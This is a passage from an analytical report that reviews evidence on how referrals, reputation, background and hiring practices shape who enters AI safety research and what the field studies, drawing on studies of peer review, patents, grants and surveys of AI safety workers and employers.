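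Authors' names also influence which papers reviewers recommend. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference in which each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Reviewers who saw the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from top universities and 2.10 times for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who cannot see names has a 50% chance of recommending a paper, seeing them would raise the chance to 62%, 61% and 68% respectively.

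The names affected reviewers' choices even before anyone read the papers in full. Reviewers at such conferences bid for the papers they want to review. Those who could see names made 22% fewer bids than those who could not, and they favoured papers from well-known universities and companies. But the experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it cannot show whether the names misled reviewers or gave them useful information.

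Reviewers still disagree when names are hidden. The Santa Fe Institute's *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review* describes a study in which Tim Pleskac and colleagues had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with and without names. Reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with senior coauthors. They also favoured first authors who were doctoral students and marked down Asian first authors, according to *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, a summary from the research society INFORMS. Fewer than half of the submissions that came top under one system also came top under the other. With that much disagreement, many people just below any cut-off are there because of bad luck.

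### Referrals and acquaintances

Employers hire applicants with a referral more readily than similar applicants without one. An ordinary company cannot tell whether this preference is justified, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have worked. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) recruited workers on oDesk, a website where mostly American employers hire remote workers from around the world, and asked them to refer others. They then hired every applicant, referred or not, so they could compare how the two groups worked. The sample was 1,266 people, including those who made the referrals.

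The workers with referrals performed better and were less likely to quit, even when they had no contact with the person who referred them. Their CVs did not account for the difference. Pallais and Sands found no evidence that referred workers worked harder out of loyalty to the referrer. The best explanation is that people know things about their acquaintances that a CV leaves out, and pass some of this on by choosing whom to refer.

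This is the strongest case for using contacts in hiring, since a gatekeeper who trusts a colleague's recommendation may be using good information. But the result concerns averages, and many people without a referral will be better than many who have one. *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, notes that workers without social connections may lose out. The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to give applicants a paid trial task. Pallais and Sands learned who was good by giving everyone the work to do, and an employer could learn much of what a referral reveals in the same way.

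Workers with referrals did particularly well when they worked alongside the person who had referred them, so some of the benefit came from the pairing. A mentor who picks a student she already knows may get better work from him than another mentor would, and his record will then make him look more able than an equally good student she didn't know.

Contacts also help people find jobs. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because they hear about different openings. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, tested the idea on LinkedIn, a professional networking site that suggests people its users may know. LinkedIn had randomly varied how many of these suggestions were weak ties, meaning people who shared few connections with the user. The experiments covered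 more than 20 million people over five years, during which they formed 2 billion new connections and took 600,000 new jobs.

Moderately weak ties led to more job changes than either strong ties or ties between people with almost no contacts in common. MIT News reported that weak ties helped most in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, such as software.

The suggestions varied at random, so people who received more weak ties were no more skilled than the rest. So the contacts themselves changed who got jobs. This is better evidence than a survey in which successful people say contacts helped them, since ability may have brought them both the contacts and the job. But the experiment does not show that the total number of jobs grew.

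### Country of birth and family income

The studies of grants and prizes start with people who have already become scientists. To learn how many able people never get that far, researchers need a measure of ability from before anyone's career began, such as scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Higher scorers went on to do more in mathematics, so the contest measures something that matters for research. Yet participants from low-income countries later had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from rich countries.

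The comparison may understate the loss, because a teenager who matches a well-coached rival without much coaching is probably more gifted. But some of the missing mathematicians may have preferred medicine or business, and publication counts cannot distinguish people who chose another career freely from those who had no alternative. The counts also don't show whether lack of money, distance or a shortage of contacts did the most harm, since people in poor countries tend to face all three.

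Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who becomes an inventor in America?*, found a similar gap within one rich country. They linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Test scores from early childhood explained relatively little of the difference.

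Bell and colleagues found that children who grew up among inventors were more likely to become inventors. Children from an area with many inventors in one technology were more likely to patent in that technology, and girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up around women inventors. Bell and colleagues suspect that role models and contacts matter more than good schools or rich parents, which would be expected to help with every technology alike. This is one of the few results here that concerns what people work on as well as whether they enter a field.

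Bell and colleagues found that people from poor families were just as scarce among the inventors of the most influential patents as among inventors in general. If the people who stay away would have invented little of importance, poor families should have been better represented among the most influential inventors. Some of the people who never became inventors would therefore probably have been very good at it.

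### How far the results apply to AI safety

None of these researchers studied people in AI safety, so the results carry over only where the conditions are similar. The discouraging effect of rejection probably applies, because fellowships are so selective that most able applicants will be rejected at least once. The applicants in the Netherlands who narrowly lost mostly stayed in academia, where colleagues could urge them to apply again. A programmer in Kampala who fails to get a fellowship goes back to an unrelated job and may have nobody to tell him that he came close.

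Reputation may matter more in AI safety than it did for the investigators' articles. There, it helped most when the subject was new, the work crossed several fields and the author was not yet well known, as is true of most fellowship applicants. But in a small field, gatekeepers often know a candidate's work firsthand and have less need to rely on reputation. That knowledge reduces uncertainty only about candidates who already have contacts.

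The case for referrals is harder to apply to AI safety research. Pallais and Sands paid for simple tasks whose results they could check quickly. In research, it may take months to tell whether someone is good at the work, which could make a well-informed reference more valuable. The delay also gives referees more room to recommend people whose opinions they share.

The studies of olympiad participants and inventors describe obstacles that arise long before a fellowship. If few people from poor families or poor countries reach the stage of applying, even a fair programme will admit few of them. We therefore cannot conclude from a count of fellowship holders alone that the programmes are at fault.

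A fellowship could repeat the Dutch comparison with its own records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the Dutch one (26% against 10%) at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 90 applicants it narrowly accepted and 90 it narrowly rejected. MATS could probably find that many over several rounds. Detecting the gap that Traag and colleagues found, 20% against 18%, would take about 6,000 people on each side, more than twice the number expected to finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026. A single programme that found no difference could therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

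## Evidence that who does science affects what is studied

Entry barriers can narrow research only if the people they keep out would have worked on something different. Most evidence on this comes from medicine, where large databases sort papers, patents and grant applications by subject.

Newcomers might change what a field studies in three ways. Their experience can give them interests that others lack. Joseph, for example, might be the first on his team to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Luganda. They can bring methods from another discipline, as an economist does when joining a team of programmers. And outsiders may feel freer to disagree with a field's dominant group, because they don't rely on it for jobs, references or friends.

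### Who chooses which topics

Between 2011 and 2015, white applicants for the standard NIH research grant were 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely to succeed as Black applicants, according to *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation*. *Steps towards equity in research* describes a 2019 study by Travis Hoppe and colleagues, which found that Black applicants more often proposed research on subjects such as community and population health, and that applications on those subjects succeeded less often. The choice of topic accounted for just over 20% of the gap in success rates.

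Hoppe's team wondered whether reviewers were biased against these topics. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and two colleagues, 2021) reexamined the data to find out. All four worked at the NIH, and Lauer had taken part in the earlier study. They kept only the 96,697 applications that reviewers were seeing for the first time and sorted them into 148 topics. Fifteen of the topics accounted for half of the applications from Black scientists but only a quarter of everyone else's.

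Reviewers picked 47% of the applications on those fifteen topics for full discussion, compared with 46% of the others, and gave both groups almost the same scores. Yet the NIH funded 8.2% of the applications on the fifteen topics and 8.8% of the others. Lauer and colleagues traced most of this difference to budgets. An application to the NIH competes for the money of whichever institute covers its subject, so a topic can be funded less often even when reviewers rate it as highly as others. The National Eye Institute funded more than 15% of its applications, while the institute for minority health, which had the highest share of Black applicants, funded 6%.

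Kozlowski and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, found a similar link between researchers' identities and their topics across American science. They inferred race and gender from authors' names, a method that misclassifies some people but can still show broad patterns. They overstate the NIH research, though, when they write that topic choice "largely explained" Black applicants' lower success, since Hoppe's figure leaves almost 80% of the gap to other causes.

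Patent data show a more specific link between who inventors are and what they work on. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) used software to classify American biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 by whether they focused on women, men or neither. The sample contained 441,504 patents, Koning wrote in an article for the health website HealthyWomen. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. For majority-female teams, the figure was 18%, AFP reported.

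The difference also appeared within individual research areas, so it can't be due only to women working more often in fields such as obstetrics. McGill University's *Patently harmful* adds that women were more likely to adapt existing treatments for heart attacks, diabetes and strokes to women's needs, and to test whether an invention affected the sexes differently. Experience is a natural explanation for such choices, though it need not be the inventor's own. AFP reports that Koning took up the subject after his partner fell ill with a frightening complication of childbirth.

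Correlations like these cannot show that admitting more women or more Black scientists would change a field's research. People may choose careers in subjects they already care about, and employers may steer women towards work on products for women.

### Universities that began to admit women

Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied a case in which the student body changed for reasons unrelated to research. 76 all-male American universities began to admit women as undergraduates between 1960 and 1990. Most did so because good applicants were going elsewhere and their finances were suffering, not because their professors wanted to study women. The universities switched in different years, so Truffa and Wong could compare those that had just switched with those that had not yet.

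Within three to six years of the switch to coeducation, women's share of graduates rose from 7% to 28%. Over the same period, researchers at these universities published 44% more papers with a gender-related word in the title or abstract, or about 1.8 extra papers a year at the average university. The increase was largest where the most women enrolled. It did not begin before the switch, and it remained when Truffa and Wong added long-established mixed universities to the comparison.

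The universities appointed more women as assistant professors, but Truffa and Wong attribute only 6% of the increase in gender-related research to the change in the sex of the faculty. The universities also attracted or kept more researchers who already had some connection to gender topics. But at least 46% of the increase came from researchers changing their interests. Researchers who had published at a university before it admitted women, most of them men, wrote 57% more papers related to gender afterwards. Their output rose from 0.05 to 0.08 such papers each per year, or about one extra paper a year for every 33 researchers.

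Contact with the students seems to have caused some of this. At 22 universities whose course catalogues Truffa and Wong could read, the number of classes that dealt with gender rose by about five a year. The psychologist Roy Schafer heard his female students at Yale object to Freud's views on women, and he published a critique of those views four years after Yale admitted women. Some psychologists may also have studied women because they were now easier to recruit. Psychologists often experiment on their own undergraduates, and the increase in psychology came mainly from experiments.

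The change in content was modest, since most of the additional papers included women in the sample or compared the sexes but did not have gender as their main subject. The result also depends on the measure. Truffa and Wong found no clear rise in gender-related papers as a share of all papers, although their data were too noisy to detect a change of the expected size.

The new students did not write the papers, so the study is weaker evidence of what different researchers would choose to study than of how researchers respond to the people around them. If the same is true of AI safety, barriers that keep unusual people out of fellowships could also affect what the fellowships' mentors think about.

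### Outsiders after the death of a star

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* using 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died while still doing research. They followed 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked and compared them with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

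After a star scientist died, former coauthors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. Most of the increase came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1% in biomedicine rose by 38%, while the number of their little-cited papers did not grow.

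The entrants worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on research from outside it. All of the growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. This is good evidence that people with different training can change how a field approaches its questions. But these scientists were already trained while the star was alive, and most stayed away until the star died. They seem to have been waiting for the freedom to use their methods.

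The stars rarely had formal power to keep anyone out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judged NIH grant applications, and three edited journals. Their eminence appears to have been enough to deter outsiders, who may have thought it pointless to compete. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with an above-average citation record, compared with 4% after the death of a less-cited star.

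Close-knit groups may also discourage outsiders. Among subfields that lost one of the more eminent stars, entry rose by about 7% where researchers tended to publish within the same circle and 14% where they did not. Entry did not rise where many of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the subfields differed in other ways, and the difference between close-knit and looser groups could be due to chance.

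The outsiders in this study had jobs, grants and a record in a neighbouring field, which most applicants to an AI safety fellowship lack. They also published no more in total than before, so their work on new subjects replaced work on their old ones. Azoulay and colleagues add that a strong leading group may help a young field, since shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results. They warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure.

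### The price of a change of topic

Who enters a field matters more when established scientists don't change topics easily, because funders then can't get neglected questions studied just by paying for them. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what it costs to get scientists to change topics. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also sets aside money for calls on topics it chooses. Myers scored how closely the wording of each call matched a scientist's past papers, then looked at who applied.

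In a simplified form of his model, a scientist's probability of applying is

*P* = *a* + *bS* + *cM* − *dN*,

where *S* is the similarity of the call to the scientist's earlier work, *M* is the money on offer and *N* is the number of competitors the scientist expects. If similarity falls by one unit, the probability of applying falls by *b*, and it takes *b*/*c* more money to restore it. The model has to include competitors because large grants attract more of them. Without that term, scientists would look less interested in money than they are.

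Getting a scientist to work on a topic one standard deviation less similar to their own required a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier draft put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers illustrates how small this change of topic is with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project one standard deviation further away would be testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV, also in monkeys. *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides (Myers, 2024), gives the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10% more money shifts a scientist's topic by roughly 1%.

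Accounts differ on whether such moves last. According to the slides, they do, but the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), summarising the earlier draft, reported that many scientists went back to their main interests when the grant ended. Paying for a change of direction may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive.

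The professors in Truffa and Wong's study changed direction without any such payment, but most of them made only small changes, as when a heart researcher starts to include women in his sample. For larger changes, a field may find it cheaper to recruit people who already care about a neglected question than to convert those who don't. If so, entry barriers do more harm, because they keep those people out. Switching topics probably takes less money in AI safety than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A researcher who experiments on openly available models has less to replace, but must still learn new methods and give up a familiar subject.

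### New ideas that few people take up

The rest of a field may also make less use of newcomers' original work. Bas Hofstra and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied the theses of nearly everyone who earned a doctorate in the United States over about three decades. They measured novelty by counting the pairs of concepts that each thesis was the first to connect, then counted how many later theses made the same connections. Students from groups underrepresented in their discipline made more new connections, but later scholars used those connections less often.

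Kozlowski and colleagues cite this kind of neglect as one reason unequal representation may hold back innovation. Low uptake does not prove prejudice, since some new ideas are bad and a connection between distant ideas may be hard for others to use. But the finding weakens the assumption that admitting a wider range of people will broaden a field. An AI safety fellowship could accept someone with an unusual question, fund the work and see it published, but the field's agenda would stay the same if nobody followed it up.

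### When mentors and funders choose the topic

Researchers' interests affect what gets studied only when the researchers have some say in it. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) found in *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* that when women's share of the inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focused on women rose by 1.2 points. But this was true only of teams that women led, and areas with more women in supporting roles produced no more inventions for women.

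Most people who enter AI safety through a fellowship start in a supporting role, on projects their mentors choose or help choose. Who enters should therefore have less effect on what gets studied in AI safety than in fields where newcomers propose their own projects. Funders weaken this effect further when they fund only certain topics or, like the NIH, give some topics a smaller budget.

The effect could appear later, once former fellows lead their own teams, but by then they may have lost the interests they came with. Myers's results suggest that scientists find it hard to leave their first topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) concludes that scientists' early choices matter a great deal because redirecting them once their careers have begun is so expensive. Beginners have no earlier research to abandon, so a mentor can steer them easily,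 but a few years later they have the same reasons as anyone else to keep their topic.

The undergraduates in Truffa and Wong's study had even less authority than a fellow, yet professors changed their research after teaching them. A mentor who spends months with someone from a different background may likewise take up a new research question. This is more likely when the fellow's experience is relevant to the research, as Joseph's knowledge of Luganda is to tests of a model's refusals. Living in Kampala seems less likely to change how someone approaches the mathematics of goal-directed systems, though a degree in an unusual subject might.

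Fellowships differ in how much freedom they give fellows to choose their topics, so comparing them could show how much assignment by mentors affects what gets studied. If entrants' backgrounds affect what they want to study, projects should differ more by background in programmes where fellows choose their own topics than in those where mentors choose. A programme could get better evidence by asking all applicants to propose a project before they meet a mentor, then comparing the proposals with the projects fellows go on to do.

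## Surveys and interviews: who works in AI safety and how they were hired

Nobody has a complete list of the people who work in AI safety, so survey results depend heavily on where surveyors look for respondents.

In spring 2024 the software company AE Studio surveyed people who do alignment research, the part of technical AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It advertised the survey almost entirely on LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported about 125 responses, from AI companies, nonprofits, fellowships and a few universities. Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some degree, and four called themselves conservative. One reader expected the survey to attract mainly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio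 replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and 75% had done it for more than a year.

Berg and colleagues give the share of men as 84% in one place and the ratio of men to women as nine to one in another. These figures are inconsistent if all the other respondents were women, because 84% would then mean a ratio of about five to one.

AI research in general is also mostly male. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024, soon after the AE Studio survey, and 81% of respondents were men. Even a random sample of 125 people has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the AE Studio survey cannot show that alignment research is more male than the rest of AI.

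The two surveys can be compared only on gender, because AE Studio's write-up gives no countries or degrees and O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers gives no ages. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 71% of AI researchers had doctorates and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 29% in the European Union, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

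Women in the AE Studio survey were more likely than men to want alignment research to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a background in a subject like computer science or mathematics. Such differences could mean that who enters the field affects what it studies. But only about 12 to 20 respondents were women, so the gaps could disappear if a few people had answered differently.

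Applications to MATS give better evidence about topics. Among 719 applicants to two rounds in 2024 and early 2025 who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men and interest in governance most towards women. MATS suspected that this reflected the applicants' disciplines, since software engineering and physics are about 80% male and the humanities about 60% female. If so, recruiting more philosophers and lawyers might change a programme's topics more than recruiting more female programmers would.

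Effective altruists, whose movement supplied many of AI safety's early members, have answered a regular survey since 2014. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 69% were men and 75% were white. Their median age was 31, up from 25 ten years earlier. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. These figures describe a group from which AI safety recruits rather than AI safety researchers themselves, because the movement also includes people who work on poverty or animal welfare, and only 18.5% of respondents named research of any kind as their main career strategy.

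None of these surveys can show how many people in AI safety had ties to the community before they entered the field. AE Studio's respondents found the survey on LessWrong, so nearly all of them must have already read the forum.

### How the guest list affects the answers

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed their invitees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The median estimate of when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 was 2033.

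The organisers published no ages, genders or countries for the respondents. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. That average came almost entirely from people who expected such powerful AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more, so a different guest list could have reversed the result. One critic estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed five schools of thought he considered separate from the dominant one, and an attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented.

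When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers in general what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The survey questions differ too much to measure the gap between these researchers and those who work in AI safety, and opinion may have changed since 2024. Some of the gap also exists because, in any field, people who worry about a problem are more likely to work on it.

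*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) sought researchers in AI safety and ethics who had at least one published paper or a senior position, and recruited them mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the 93 who answered, 71% worked in academia, and 68% had a doctorate or were completing one. North America accounted for 47% of respondents and Europe for 44%. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by contrast, university groups account for about 12% of the field's workers. That count leaves out professors who do safety work but don't call it that, while the conference attracts many academics who study the ethics and social effects of AI.

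Other surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recruited participants by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had attended a single fellowship in Cambridge. *Expert Survey* (2025) instead invited 515 people, starting with those who had written key papers in 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded. Sampling from papers depends less on personal connections, but it misses people who have not yet published and company staff whose work stays private.

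A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 read a certain forum and 400 do not. Women make up 10% of the readers and 30% of the others, so they make up 18% of the whole field. If 10% of the readers answer a survey but only 1% of the others do, the sample will contain about 60 readers and 4 others, and women will make up only 11% of it. Ten times as many responses in the same proportions would still give 11%.

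Pollsters usually correct for uneven response rates by giving extra weight to groups that answered too rarely, but they need to know how large each group really is. Nobody knows this for AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts jobs at organisations and does not record who fills them. The census in the post *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing…* was a hiring list. The post invited anyone who wanted to work on catastrophic risks from AI to submit their details, which the organisers would share with more than 100 possible employers and cofounders.

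### Why employers prefer people they know

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They most valued having worked with a candidate themselves, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted. Either counted for more than degrees, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

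MATS attributes this preference to a shortage of senior researchers. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, and organisations often have the money to pay them, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Someone who needs constant help takes up supervision time that the organisation cannot replace, so it looks for people who need little help and wants to be nearly certain about each of them.

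Some arithmetic shows how a shortage of supervisors can turn into a preference for known people. Suppose an employer gains *G* from a good hire and loses *L* from a bad one. Hiring a candidate then benefits the employer on average if the candidate's probability of being good is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Say that Ruth and Joseph, the programmers in Oakland and Kampala, each look 70% likely to do well from their applications, and that a trusted researcher's recommendation raises Ruth's figure to 85%. If *L* equals *G*, the threshold is 50% and the employer would consider either of them. If *L* is four times *G*, the threshold is 80% and the employer will consider only Ruth. On average, seven of every ten applicants rejected with Joseph's 70% probability would have done well.

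The employer would hire more strangers if it had more supervisors, which would lower *L*, or a better way to tell which strangers are good.

MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions. One person conducted all the interviews, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, because it runs a fellowship that lets employers see someone's work for months before hiring them.

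Contacts also dominate hiring for operations and management jobs, so a shortage of research supervisors cannot be the whole explanation. In 2026, two people seeking such jobs questioned senior staff at a handful of AI safety organisations. Four said personal connections were the most common way to hire, and all but one of the others implied it. Some had tried open recruitment and got few applicants, or applicants who knew little about the field. Managers who had spent their careers in AI safety or effective altruism also found it hard to judge experience in consulting or government. Yet one organisation had hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved how the organisation worked.

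The AI safety community already relied heavily on trust and reputation before the present rush of applicants, according to the 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues. Partly in response to this reliance, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code under which researchers would document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders could check their claims. Such a code could also help applicants without contacts, since employers would find a stranger's work easier to judge.

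Other interviews with employers are more encouraging. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers. They wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently from the start, but they accepted a strong record in another field. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises an 80,000 Hours survey in which several respondents thought that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. Both organisations exist partly to draw people into AI safety work, so they have a reason to sound hopeful. Even so, Barnes advises readers to attend events and meet people, especially in Washington, and BlueDot's description of a good policy lead includes a strong network.

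Barnes also reports that employers struggle to find Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI safety. We would expect these shortages if employers recruit mainly through acquaintances in California and London, although it may also be that few Mandarin speakers applied.

### Contacts and new research agendas

MATS had held 31 similar interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. It divided researchers into "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda; "connectors", who develop new agendas; and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Most organisations wanted iterators and few wanted connectors, since a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals in a few established directions to many new agendas.

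Preferences like these can narrow what gets studied, no matter who enters the field. But the interviews may understate the need for new agendas. As one reader pointed out, asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

The 2024 interviews also suggest that contacts matter most to people with new ideas. An employer can often recognise a good iterator from a coding test or a list of papers. There is no comparable test for connectors, and the most common view was that several experts need to talk with a person over weeks to judge them. Connectors also need these conversations to improve their ideas, but the experts are short of time and often work in places with restricted access. So it is much easier for Joseph to prove from Kampala that he can run experiments than to prove that his new agenda is worth pursuing.

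If MATS is right about this, hiring through contacts would directly narrow research, because it is more likely to keep out people who would change the field's questions than people who would work on existing ones. But some of this selection is reasonable, since most new agendas fail. One interviewee complained that the field already had many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good, and MATS thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors.

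In late 2025, employers still wanted iterators most. But a majority of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments.

### Automation and junior jobs

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that AI had completely changed how they worked in three years. Engineers increasingly leave whole features to AI agents, and experienced engineers get more out of the agents because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept such code, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Organisations therefore expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions without much guidance.

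These were expectations, not records of hiring. The tools have also improved since the interviews, and as agents make fewer mistakes, being able to spot those mistakes gives an engineer less of an advantage. Experience in choosing research questions may stay valuable for longer.

If employers do cut junior jobs, people will lose a place to gain experience and meet the colleagues who later vouch for them. Each employer would save its supervisors' time, but the field would train fewer new supervisors. In a few years, that would worsen the shortage of supervisors that made employers cautious.

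AI has also made written applications less informative. Recruiters in the field describe CVs that match the job advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss the experience they had listed. When employers no longer trust a good application, they have another reason to ask people they know, and Joseph has one fewer way to show a stranger how he thinks.

On the other hand, AI agents let people working alone run experiments that used to take a team. Barnes's respondents strongly advised applicants to publish their work, and Joseph can do that from anywhere. But if anyone can produce a respectable project with an agent's help, employers will learn less about an applicant from a project.

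### Experienced people from other fields

Experienced people from other fields can find entering AI safety complicated, even though some employers want seniority. The two interviewers who had studied operations hiring later interviewed 18 career changers and 7 people on the employers' side. Thirteen of the career changers, who averaged 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and government, said that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made.

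Five people on the employers' side described questions about candidates' values that in practice tested familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events and programmes candidates had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* offers a similar explanation, that some applicants with the right skills fail to show that they fit the culture and understand the field.

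Employers may also misjudge other professions. MATS's interviewees said candidates for governance jobs lacked government experience most of all. Yet someone who has worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, reports hearing from several people in AI safety that former officials are too rigid for the work.

Employers have reasons for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This is a reason to test candidates' work, since their CVs didn't predict the results.

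Most of the career changers came forward after reading the interviewers' first article about obstacles to entry, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented. The interviewers also did not separate those who had found a job from those still looking. People with bad experiences may also be overrepresented among readers who responded to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), a personal account on a forum. One of these readers, Karen Maria Alston, was struck by "the amount of persistence required simply to reach the starting line".

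An editor who spent fifteen years in Russian-language media and now lives in the United States argues that the barriers reinforce one another. Mid-career people from countries where English is not the main language often can't afford to work unpaid, have few contacts, and hold qualifications that employers don't recognise. They may also argue in an unfamiliar style. People in AI safety like writers to spell out their assumptions and say how sure they are, so someone trained to show authority through a confident synthesis may seem to be reasoning badly when only the style is different.

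In the editor's view, some of these barriers are harder to remove than others. A good public project can partly make up for an unfamiliar degree, which is why the editor has built tools for testing AI models. But nobody can create a network alone. People who watch a conference online see the talks, which are often available anyway, but miss the corridor conversations that lead to jobs.

If the barriers interlock, removing one at a time will achieve little. Suppose that 1,000 people want to enter, and that each needs enough money, useful contacts and a familiar style of argument. If 20% have each of these, independently of the others, only 8 people have all three. Grants for the 800 people who lack money would raise that number to 40. Because the grants would help only 32 of the recipients, a funder might wrongly conclude that lack of money wasn't a barrier. In reality, people who lack money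 probably tend to lack contacts too, in which case even fewer of the grants would help.

The editor acknowledges that the argument is based on personal experience, and nobody has measured how the barriers combine. A programme could measure this by randomly assigning applicants to receive money, introductions, both or neither. If the barriers reinforce each other, receiving both should help more than the separate effects of money and introductions added together.

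### Are referrals worth the cost?

The online experiment described earlier supports hiring through contacts, since workers with referrals performed better. AI safety employers also have a practical reason to hire this way. One recent advertisement for a single job in the field drew 670 applications, and an organisation with two busy supervisors can't be expected to investigate hundreds of strangers.

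People like Joseph are at a disadvantage. His lecturer may judge research as well as anyone in Berkeley, but an employer who has never heard of the lecturer cannot know this.

Hiring through contacts can also be bad for the field, even when it works for one employer. An organisation that hires someone its staff already know often takes that person from another organisation or hires someone who would soon have found a similar job. This saves the organisation time, but the number of people employers trust stays about the same. Reliance on contacts also discourages criticism. One career changer kept quiet about an organisation's poor hiring process because it was also one of their references and was in close touch with other possible employers.

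Fellowships can give people new contacts, such as a mentor who has watched them work for three months and can vouch for them. People interviewed by MATS suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation of their judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows who started with few contacts in the field, but it would put everyone who didn't get into a fellowship further behind.

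Some employers also proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a fellowship allows but would leave less room for research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A four-week trial would also require most people with a job to take a month off or resign.

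The editor suggests small paid projects with a definite result, which someone like Joseph could do in the evenings. Employers could use them to judge strangers who write code or run experiments. They would be less useful for judging someone with a new research agenda, because any task short enough to assign may not show the agenda's value.

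## Fellowship records: who is admitted and what applying costs

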